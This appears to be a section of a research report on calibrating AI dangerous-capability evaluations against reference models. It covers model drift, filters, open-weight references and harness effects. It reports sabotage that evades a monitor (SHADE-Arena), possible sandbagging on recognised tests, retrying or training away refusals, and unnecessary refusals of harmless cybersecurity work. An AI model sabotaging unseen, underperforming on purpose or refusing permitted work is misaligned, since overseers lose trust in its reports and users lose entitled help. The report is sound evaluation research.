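A hosted model can also drift, meaning that its behaviour changes while its name stays the same. Much of the early concern about drift goes back to a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Because the study compared successive versions, it shows how much an update can change a model but provides little evidence about whether a fixed snapshot stays the same.

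*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) tested four GPT models repeatedly over 18 months, using the same prompts and test set each time. The models had to use a compound's chemical formula to predict its band gap, a property that affects how well it conducts electricity. Their average error differed from its long-run mean by up to 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

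Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43% to OpenAI's change to the service on 20 November 2024. OpenAI's deprecation list includes a GPT-4o snapshot with that date in its name. The jump may therefore have occurred because an undated name, such as "gpt-4o", began to point to the new snapshot. If so, a developer that requested the August snapshot by its full name would have avoided the jump. The smaller variations are harder to interpret because the researchers don't separate changes in the models from ordinary randomness in their answers.

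*LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports a sharper change in ChatGPT-5's behaviour. It tested the model through the API in October 2025 with SpiralBench, which scores harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations, and compared the results with those SpiralBench had published in August. In August, the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio was roughly reversed. Different testers ran the two rounds, so differences in setup may have contributed. They probably don't explain the whole change, though, because GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two rounds.

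*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites this result and adds that OpenAI can point the API name involved to an updated version. The two most dramatic cases may therefore both involve undated names. They are good reasons to use dated snapshots for reference runs, but they are not evidence that dated snapshots drift.

The API that serves a snapshot can change even if the snapshot doesn't. Many test harnesses set the sampling temperature, but Google deprecated this setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October. Older versions of Anthropic's API still accept it for models before Claude 4.7. A developer that tested a reference model at a particular temperature may need to stay on an old API version to repeat the run.

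A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeatedly sent GPT-4o mini the same prompts at that setting and reports a unique-answer rate of about 24%. The figure is rough, since it counts any change of wording as a different answer, and the model version named in the study isn't on OpenAI's list. Still, testers looking for drift should compare success rates rather than the text of individual answers.

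### Measuring drift with a stated resolution

Kaplan complains that studies of drift in deployed models don't state how small a change they could have detected. His method is based on how laboratories calibrate a scale. It starts with a null test, which compares two independent samples of answers from the same model. The difference should be zero, so any difference he measures shows how much apparent drift is noise. He then tests models he has changed by known amounts. When he finds no difference, he reports how large a change could still have gone unnoticed.

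He tried this on two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. To produce drift, he fine-tuned them on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. He then asked them 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, and gave them 35 harmful requests. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers rather than from the AI judge that graded them, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

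Kaplan found that the drift appeared in some kinds of behaviour but not others, and that a single overall score would have missed it. A developer should therefore check a reference model for drift separately in cyber, biology and any other area it tests.

Kaplan also found that reasoning can hide drift. With step-by-step reasoning on, Qwen's answers looked normal even when three-quarters of its training advice had been harmful, and they changed visibly only at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A check run with reasoning on could therefore pass a reference that behaves differently on a task set run with reasoning off. The models were small, Kaplan caused the drift himself, and he measured behaviour, so the same precision may not carry over to hazard tasks on a large hosted model.

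### Filters and account rules

A hosted model's hazard scores can also change while its weights stay the same, because owners often run filters that block dangerous requests and can adjust them separately. Suppose a reference model could solve half of a developer's cyber tasks, but a filter blocks 20% of all the tasks at random, so the model scores 40%. If the owner tightens the filter to block 40%, the score falls to 30%, and every tested model appears to gain 0.44 in log-odds relative to the reference. The same filter change would probably not affect scores on an ordinary mathematics test.

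Account rules can create a similar gap between two developers on the same day. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two levels of cyber access for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to its *Changelog*. Blue covers work such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware with general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the example panel. Suppose A has approved access and B doesn't, and on equally hard tasks the reference scores 50% for A but only 30% for B because it refuses B more often. B would conclude that its tasks are harder than A's by 0.85, and its own model would look more capable by the same amount.

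Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much a real change in filters or access affects hazard scores, so the size of the problem is unknown. A reference model's owner often competes with the developers that test against it, which gives the owner an incentive to tighten the filters and make competitors' models look more dangerous by comparison. There is no evidence that any company has done this deliberately. Developers could reduce the risk by asking owners to give every participant the same unfiltered access and to announce any change to it.

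Developers should record blocked requests separately from failed attempts so they can tell a filter change from a change in the model. They can also pair some hazard tasks with harmless ones that need similar skills, such as attacking a network program and repairing one. If the reference model gets worse only at the attacks, the filter is the most likely cause. If it gets worse at both, the model or the software that serves it has probably changed.

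### Checking for a change

The simplest precaution is to request a dated snapshot and save the model name returned with each answer. This would expose rerouting if the API reports the name of the model that replied rather than the one requested. It wouldn't reveal a new filter, a fault in the service or an unannounced change to the snapshot. To detect these, a developer needs to run a fixed set of check tasks on each reference model before and after every test campaign.

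The number of attempts a developer needs depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. The table assumes that the reference originally solves half the check tasks, that attempts are independent, and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

| Success rate falls from 50% to | Change in log-odds | Attempts needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
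| 30% | 0.85 | about 90 |
| 40% | 0.41 | about 384 |
| 45% | 0.20 | about 1,560 |
| 48.75% | 0.05 | about 25,100 |

The last row shows the bias from the bridge example. A shift that small is practically impossible to detect at any one replacement, but it adds up to 0.20 over four replacements.

Repeating the same check tasks in both periods requires fewer attempts than the table shows, because the developer can compare the periods task by task. If differences between tasks account for half the variation in single attempts, a developer needs about 192 attempts in each period to catch a fall to 40%. Problems with the owner's servers raise the number needed, because a bad day can affect many attempts at once. Spreading the attempts over several days reduces this effect.

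Check tasks should be short. Running 384 attempts would cost about $900 at the $2.34 per task that Artificial Analysis reported for Claude Opus 5, but nearly $44,000 at the $114 estimated earlier for a long cyber attack. Developers could share harmless check tasks and divide the attempts among themselves, since a change in the model should affect every developer. Each would still need some hazard tasks of its own to detect filters that treat its account or tasks differently.

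A reference model may have changed even if a check finds no significant change. If it scores 50% on 384 independent attempts in each period, its true rate could still have moved by about seven points in either direction. Developers should publish that range with their results. They will also get false alarms. With four references and one test for each, the chance of at least one is about 19%, so it makes sense to repeat a failed check before acting on it.

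If the second check also fails, the developer should set aside that reference's results since the last successful check. It can't build a bridge to the changed version because it can no longer run the old one. It can keep the scale with the remaining references if at least two of them still pass.

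## Open-weight models as fixed references

Nobody can retire, reroute or filter a model that a developer has already downloaded. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists this as a benefit of open weights. Bridge runs with an open-weight reference model therefore have no deadline. A developer that joins the scheme two years late can still run R1 on its own tasks, provided that someone has kept the files and R1 can still solve some of those tasks.

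### What a download fixes

A model's weights are a long list of numbers stored in files. Anyone can compute the files' hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one number changes. If two developers get the same hash, they have the same weights.

The weights don't produce answers by themselves. A chat template turns the conversation into the exact text format the model was trained on. Serving software runs the model on particular chips at a particular numerical precision, and picks each token according to sampling settings such as temperature. When the model calls a tool, a parser has to find the command in its output and pass it to the harness. Two developers using identical weights can differ on any of these.

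vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much can go wrong. vLLM is a widely used program for serving open-weight models. An engineer used it to run Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's own API had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on these requests, but the downloaded model produced only 218.

The engineer found three faults. vLLM dropped a setting that tells the template to mark the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the text instead of replying. The template also garbled empty messages in the conversation history, and the parser rejected tool calls with slightly irregular names. After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's API blocks such calls with an extra component that vLLM lacked.

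Moonshot's corrections changed a configuration file but not the weights, so a hash of the weights would have been the same before and after. Developers therefore need to hash every file in the download. They also shouldn't treat the downloaded Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 on Moonshot's API as the same reference, because the API includes software that the download doesn't.

### Differences between hosts

Many companies host the same open-weight models, so comparing their results can show how much the set-up matters. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses an early comparison of hosts running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition, with 32 runs each. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, Microsoft Azure had 80% and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, had 36.7%. Azure was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested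 reasoning effort and ran everything at medium. Azure fixed this within days and also reached 93.3%.

A year later, hosts still differed. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced an index that compares each host's copy of a model with a reference copy, which Artificial Analysis runs itself following the developer's instructions. The index gives equal weight to tool calling, hard reasoning and recall from long documents. On tool calling, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, while the reference copy scored 37%. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the worst scored half the reference result or less on the reasoning test. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

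The drop from 37% to 22% is 0.73 in log-odds. If scores on hazard tasks fell as much, a developer that ran its reference on one of the weaker hosts would measure a lead for its new model that is 0.73 larger, which is more than the 0.54 gap between A's and B's models in the earlier example.

Overall scores can hide such a fault. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* lists 16 hosts with overall scores from 70% to 101% of the reference. A host with 22% on tool calling and perfect results on the other two tests would still score 86% overall. Cyber tasks depend heavily on tools, so testers should check the tool-calling result separately. Amazon's service, one of the weakest in 2025, now has the highest score on the list. The 2025 tests were different from these, but a rented open-weight model can evidently change without a change of name, much as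 a closed one can.

Running the model in-house doesn't remove all variation. Nils Durner reports on his personal blog that security test results for the smaller gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 points or more between two set-ups. The set-ups used different chips and different serving software, so either could be the cause. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* gave that model 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Two weeks later, a joint assessment by CAISI and the UK institute gave it 24%. Neither publication explains the difference, which is small (0.15 in log-odds) but about as large as the error developers might aim for in a bridge run.

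Some variation is random. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. A computer that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first. Serving software may change the order depending on how many requests it is processing at once, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks and then everything after it. Nicholson found different answers in about 9% of runs of a small Llama model on a single machine at a temperature of zero. She also cites a study in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters always gave identical output, while a 120-billion-parameter model did so in only about 12.5% of runs. Like her earlier figure for GPT-4o mini, these figures measure changes in wording, not changes in whether the model succeeded.

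### The reference package

To make results repeatable, developers would have to share a complete description of the set-up along with the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* comes close to a model for this, since it lists the files, software, chips and main launch settings for each of its own reference copies. A package for hazard tests would need a few more items:

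| Part | What to record | Public example |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Source, version and a hash of every file, including the chat template | The GLM-5.2-FP8 files on Hugging Face |
| Precision | Number format of the weights and of the calculations | FP8 (8 bits per number) |
| Serving software | Exact versions, a saved copy of the software and all launch settings | SGLang 0.5.13 with CUDA 13.0 |
| Hardware | Type and number of chips | Eight Nvidia B200 GPUs |
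| Parsers | Programs that separate reasoning and tool calls from the answer | glm45 for reasoning, glm47 for tools |
| Generation settings | Temperature, other sampling settings, reasoning level, context and output limits | Temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 for Kimi K2.6 |
| Prompts | System prompt and any required answer format | Z.ai's answer format for mathematics |
| Harness | Agent version, tools, internet access, attempts and token budget | CAISI's runs with the ReAct agent in Inspect, an open-source testing program |
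| Refusals | Whether to retry a refused task, and how often | UK AISI's repeat attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Check scores | Expected results on public tasks, with a margin of error | 91.4% ± 2.0 for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond |

Small omissions in the description of a test setup matter. In its GLM-5.2 entry, Artificial Analysis identifies the software image by the label "latest", which can later point to a different image. For gpt-oss-120b, it gives a numbered version instead. Prompts matter too, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without the answer format that Z.ai recommends.

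Token budgets need a counting rule, because without one, two developers could both report a "limit of four million tokens" and allow very different amounts of work. CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. Under that rule, the 100-million-token attempt from the earlier cost estimate would count as 3.9 million tokens, because most of it is repeated input.

Each developer can test its copy of the model against the check scores, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and on a mathematics competition, partly to check that rounding the weights to 8 bits hadn't weakened the model. But science questions wouldn't reveal a broken tool-call parser, so a package for cyber tests also needs a check that uses tools.

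Moonshot has published checks of this kind. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes the first, which replays a fixed set of conversations on another company's copy of Kimi K2 and compares the tool calls with those from the official API. The vLLM engineer's 4,000 requests came from this check. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later version with six checks. The first tests whether the host enforces the right sampling settings, because Moonshot had traced many bad scores to incorrect settings. The other five cover two kinds of image input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming as an agent. The long answers are meant to expose memory faults and rounding damage that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, or 240 GPU-hours, which is little compute compared with a large set of hazard tests.

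### Keeping hazard tasks private

Running an open-weight reference model in-house keeps hazard tasks away from rivals and avoids the filters and account rules that affect hosted models. Special access to a hosted model is less dependable. CAISI tested US models with their system-level safeguards off, but the public can't use those versions, and a company may be less willing to offer them to a competitor than to a government tester.

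Using an open-weight model hosted by a third party protects privacy less well. The model's developer doesn't receive the tasks, but the host does, and the host's set-up may also be faulty. A middle option is for the developer running the tests to install the model on rented servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models. That developer then controls the software and settings, but still has to trust the cloud company, which may have AI models of its own.

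Downloaded models can still refuse tasks, because some of their safety training is in the weights. Whether they refuse depends on how the tasks are worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks in a separate refusal test. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's short cyber tasks, but a few repeat attempts got around the refusals.

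Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away. The result would be a cleaner capability reference, but it would be a new model with a new hash, and the extra training might change its abilities. Developers would have to agree on one modified version and share it privately, since publishing it would also help attackers. Retrying refused tasks is simpler and probably good enough for cyber tests. It may not work for biology, where CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked more questions than other Chinese models.

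### Hardware, licences and origin

GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 753 gigabytes, so the model needs a server with several large GPUs. The smaller gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100 GPU (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The expense of running GLM-5.2 would be a bigger burden for small auditors and university groups than for companies that train frontier models, which have thousands of such GPUs.

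UK AISI estimates that one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at their developers' prices, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At those rates, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost $46,000, $1,190 and about $85,000, respectively. A developer that runs the open-weight models on its own servers could pay more or less, depending on how busy it keeps them.

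Licences are a minor obstacle. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use and modification, and gpt-oss-120b has the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. But Epoch AI's data lists Kimi K2 Thinking and Google's Gemma 4 31B as having restrictions on use, which a developer would have to check before building a scale on them.

The models' origin is a harder problem, because the strongest open-weight models that government testers have examined all come from China. Some developers may have contracts or policies that forbid their use. The models' answers also show evidence of political influence. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Such influence should have little effect on whether a model can break into an English-language test network, but the result shows that the language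 of a prompt can change a model's behaviour.

A more serious worry is that a model might have hidden behaviours, such as deliberately performing badly on tests it recognises. There is no public evidence of this in the models discussed here. Such behaviour would distort comparisons between developers if the model recognised some task sets and not others. Having the weights lets specialists examine the model's internals, which is relevant to the EU's demand for insight into a reference, covered in a later section. The weights don't reveal what data the model was trained on, and Z.ai hasn't disclosed this for GLM-5.2. Developers can at least run the reference on machines with no outside connection, so that it can't send tasks anywhere.

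The obvious American substitute, gpt-oss, is too weak. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b an index value of only 140.8, and the frontier is now at about 168. On the easy task set from the example panel, where a frontier model scores 95%, it would score about 7%. In CAISI's December 2025 results, though, gpt-oss scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on one cyber benchmark (49.5% against 40.0%) and lower on another (42.2% against 50.5%). Muse Spark Open, which Artificial Analysis began covering in November 2026, may be a better candidate. Epoch AI puts Meta's hosted Muse Spark at 155, above GLM-5.2's 152, but the open version may not be equally capable.

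### How far open-weight models lag

Several organisations have estimated how many months the best open-weight models are behind, much as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General benchmarks | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
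| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

The subject alone can't explain the differences between these results. Open-weight models look weaker at cyber than in general in Epoch AI's two figures, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. The length of the tasks seems to matter more. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at the short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at the network attack, with 100 million tokens per attempt. On the network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. UK AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. UK AISI also treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than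 short tasks.

The measured lag also depends on timing. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 matched models from before the jump, so its four-month lag doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to match the newer ones. GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI ranked as the best open-weight model for cyber in October, had to catch up with that jump. Its longer lag may therefore reflect faster progress at the frontier rather than slower progress by Z.ai. UK AISI may also have slightly overestimated the lags, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

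A model's usefulness as a reference depends on its score, which a lag in months also doesn't show. A score of roughly 20% to 80% suits a reference, and GLM-5.2 has scored within that range twice. On CAISI's tests, it solved 39% of a set of hard capture-the-flag exercises, where the best model solved 71%. On ExploitBench, it scored 21%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is stronger but shows where the limit lies. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through:

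| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be from below 1% to about 45%. K3 is at the bottom of the scale on the most severe kind of exploit, so a developer could report only a minimum distance from it. But the ExploitBench score also counts earlier stages, such as making the program crash, and K3's result on that score is well within the measurable range. Developers of hard cyber tasks can therefore keep an open-weight reference useful by scoring intermediate steps. The margin of error then depends on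 the number of attacks rather than the number of steps, as with other grouped tasks.

The institutes first published these results before Moonshot released the weights, and K3's hosting limited which tests they could run. A developer that downloads K3 should rerun the public tests before relying on the figures.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models since January have been 8 index points behind the frontier on average. With the slopes used earlier, such a model would score between 16% and 34% on tasks where the frontier model scores 50%, and it would have the shorter useful life already estimated for that gap. An open-weight model therefore works better as the lower reference in a pair, with a stronger hosted model as the upper one. When the hosted model is retired, the open-weight model remains available for bridge runs.

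New open-weight references may not always be available, because developers have the most reason to withhold the models that would be the best references for dangerous tasks. For example, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its cyber abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, though it did release the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash.

### Leaked tasks

A frozen model can't learn tasks that leak after its release, but newer models can. Suppose that R1 scores 30% on A's 100 tasks and A's new model would score 50% on ability alone, a distance of 0.85. If 20 of the tasks have leaked into the new model's training data, it may solve all 20 and half of the other 80. Its score would then rise to 60% and the distance to 1.25, although the model is no more able. At the recent pace of progress, frontier models take about two months to gain the extra 0.41 on a steep task set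 and about four months on a shallow one.

Part of the growing gap between an old reference model and new models may exist because the new models memorized test tasks that leaked into their training data. A newer reference might have memorized the same tasks, which would hide the leak without correcting for it. An old reference can't have memorized the tasks if its release predates them, but it could still look up the answers if the test harness gives it internet access.

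A frozen reference also helps to detect leaks. A could write fresh tasks of the same kind and run both models on them. If the new model scores 60% on the old tasks and 50% on the fresh ones, the fresh tasks may be harder. But if R1 scores 30% on both sets, they are probably about equally hard, and a leak becomes the more likely explanation. With 100 tasks in each set, the new model's extra drop of 0.41 in log-odds has a standard error of 0.42, so A couldn't distinguish it from chance. A would need about 415 tasks in each set for a drop of that size to be just significant, or somewhat fewer if the two models tend to solve the same tasks.

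## Are the reference and the tested model elicited alike?

Extra elicitation of the tested model can inflate its lead over a reference, just as leaked tasks can. The developer's elicitation cancels out of the formula for that lead only if it raises both models' log-odds by the same amount. Identical settings don't guarantee this, because the same setting can help one model and hurt another.

Suppose B spent weeks on the harness for its own model, while R1 scored 10% with a default one. A better harness would have added 0.6 to R1's log-odds and raised its score to about 17%. B's model would then be 1.19 above R1 instead of 1.79, slightly less than A's model, at 1.25. Even a smaller shortfall matters, because the two tested models would have tied if R1 had solved 16 of B's 100 tasks instead of 10.

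Adding reference models doesn't solve this. If B under-elicited R2 as much as R1, the distance between the two references would stay at 2.20, but the correct position for B's model would be 0.54 instead of 0.82, which would put it below A's model at 0.64. The check with R3 wouldn't detect the error if R3 were equally under-elicited, because all three references would keep the same relative positions.

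A comparison between developers requires slightly less than equal elicitation. If A and B both favour their own models by 0.3, both models' distances from the reference are too large by 0.3, but the gap between the two models is still correct as long as the task sets have the same slope. The gap is wrong if one developer favours its own model more than the other does. Readers can rarely tell whether this has happened, because model reports give little detail on elicitation.

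### Why the effort is rarely equal

A developer has usually worked with its own model for months and can change the model itself. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, commits it to fine-tuning the model on the capability under test, optimising its prompts and connecting it to whichever tools help most. A developer can rarely do all of this with a competitor's hosted model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators often have only "black-box" access, which lets them send prompts and read answers but not fine-tune the model or examine its internals. A developer that uses a reference model through an ordinary API is in much the same position.

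Refusals also create inequality when, as in an earlier example, a hosted reference has its safeguards on and the tested model doesn't.

Some models also decline to answer when they are unsure. In OpenAI's (2025) hallucination tests, Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. If a biology test counts missing answers as wrong, a cautious reference model would score below its real knowledge. A prompt that asks for a best guess every time would probably raise its score more than the score of a model that guesses anyway.

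### Identical coaching with opposite effects

The clearest evidence from hazard tasks comes from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *ExploitBench* tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Each model had three runs per flaw and up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking and one tool call. All the models used the same prompt, tools and harness.

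Lee and Brumley then repeated the test with automatic coaching. The harness prompted a model to submit its work after 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate once it had used three-quarters of its turns, and to continue if it stopped early. The table counts the flaws on which a model reached at least the third of five levels, meaning it could read or corrupt memory inside the browser engine in a controlled way.

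| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 13 of 41 | 16 of 41 | −0.32 |
| Same coaching for both | 22 of 41 | 8 of 41 | 1.56 |
| The better set-up for each model | 22 of 41 | 16 of 41 | 0.59 |

If Gemini were the reference, GPT-5.5 would be slightly behind it without coaching and far ahead with coaching, even though both models have the same settings in each comparison. The change of 1.88 is more than three times the 0.54 gap between A's and B's models. Its standard error is about 0.68 if all four results are independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Part of Gemini's fall comes from API failures, which became about three times as common with coaching and ended some runs early. These failures don't reflect Gemini's hacking skill, but they would still have lowered the reference score.

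Coaching made little difference to the Claude models. Opus 4.7 reached the third level on 12 flaws with or without it. GPT-5.5 would therefore be 0.12 ahead of Opus 4.7 without coaching and 1.03 ahead with it.

Lee and Brumley also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. It reached the third level on 20 flaws, almost as many as with coaching, at about $10 per run instead of $51. In Codex, GPT-5.5 also ran code of its choice on one flaw, which it never did in the common harness. Unequal elicitation matters most when models are close in ability, but GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview are far apart at this highest level. Mythos Preview ran code of its choice on 18 flaws in the common harness without coaching, so the difference between the two models is much larger than any effect of the harness.

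### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how large a harness effect can be, though it is not a hazard test. It gives a model simple games without instructions and scores how efficiently the model completes them compared with people. The score isn't a success rate, so the log-odds formula doesn't apply directly.

In September 2026, the benchmark's owner, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The "Standard" harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

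| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference only in the Standard harness, where Astra did worse at low effort than at none. So a rule that both models must run at "low" would have very different effects depending on the harness.

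OpenAI had complained about the benchmark's harness two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

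OpenAI ran that test itself and has an interest in higher scores for its models. But ARC Prize's own results for Astra, on games that aren't public, show the same effect. Neither source reports what a Claude or Gemini model would gain from its owner's features, so the results don't show how a ranking of companies would change.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it puts every model behind the same minimal interface. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings that its models were trained with and that customers use. For hazard tests, OpenAI's argument is stronger, because an attacker can use a provider's features too, and few capable attackers would choose a harness that discards the model's reasoning.

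Running the two models in different harnesses is worse than running both in either one. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had not. When both use that harness, the gap is 55 points instead of 92. A developer would make the same mistake by running Sol, which is on the example panel, in a generic harness and its own model in a customised one.

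### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The closest existing case to the proposal is from June and July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Most of the tests measured harmful tendencies, such as helping a user plan a crime, rather than dangerous skills. Both companies relaxed the external filters on their APIs so that the tests could run.

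*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic ran most of its tool-use tests in a text-only harness that it had built and optimised for Claude. Models had to write tool calls as ordinary text between special tags instead of using OpenAI's tool-calling method. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by announcing a tool call and ending their turn without making it. Anthropic left out o3-pro because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

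Reasoning settings also differed. In its largest set of tests, Anthropic turned off Claude's extended thinking but compared it with OpenAI models that always reason. OpenAI left Claude's reasoning on in most of its tests. The models also differed in how readily they refused, even with the filters relaxed. The AI judge found serious unnecessary refusals in about 4% of o3's transcripts and under 1% of Claude Sonnet 4's, most often when the task was harmless work in a field such as cybersecurity.

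One of Anthropic's tests, SHADE-Arena, did measure a dangerous skill. The model has to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded at sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its own software, which didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. A reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that Claude was far more dangerous.

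Anthropic could detect the problem because the test includes ordinary tasks. If a poor harness handicaps a model, the model should do worse on both the ordinary task and the harmful one. When Anthropic compared each model's success on the two, most of the gap between the companies disappeared, though o3 still did worse at sabotage than expected and o4-mini did better. The harmless paired tasks suggested earlier for detecting filter changes could serve the same purpose. The correction works only if the harness affects both kinds of task equally.

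OpenAI's tests were biased in the other direction. In one of them, OpenAI elicited its own models harder than Claude. Human testers had searched for conversations that would make particular OpenAI models break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed them to Claude. The Claude models resisted better than o3, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the prompts targeted its own models. Claude may have had weaknesses that nobody had searched for.

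Neither company was willing to make precise comparisons. OpenAI cited differences in access and its deep familiarity with its own models, and Bowman and colleagues gave similar reasons. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because two well-resourced, cooperating companies still didn't trust the measured differences between their models. However, both had deliberately made few changes to their tools because the pilot was a one-off. A reference model that a developer expects to use for a year or more would justify more work on the harness.

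### National institutes running the same models

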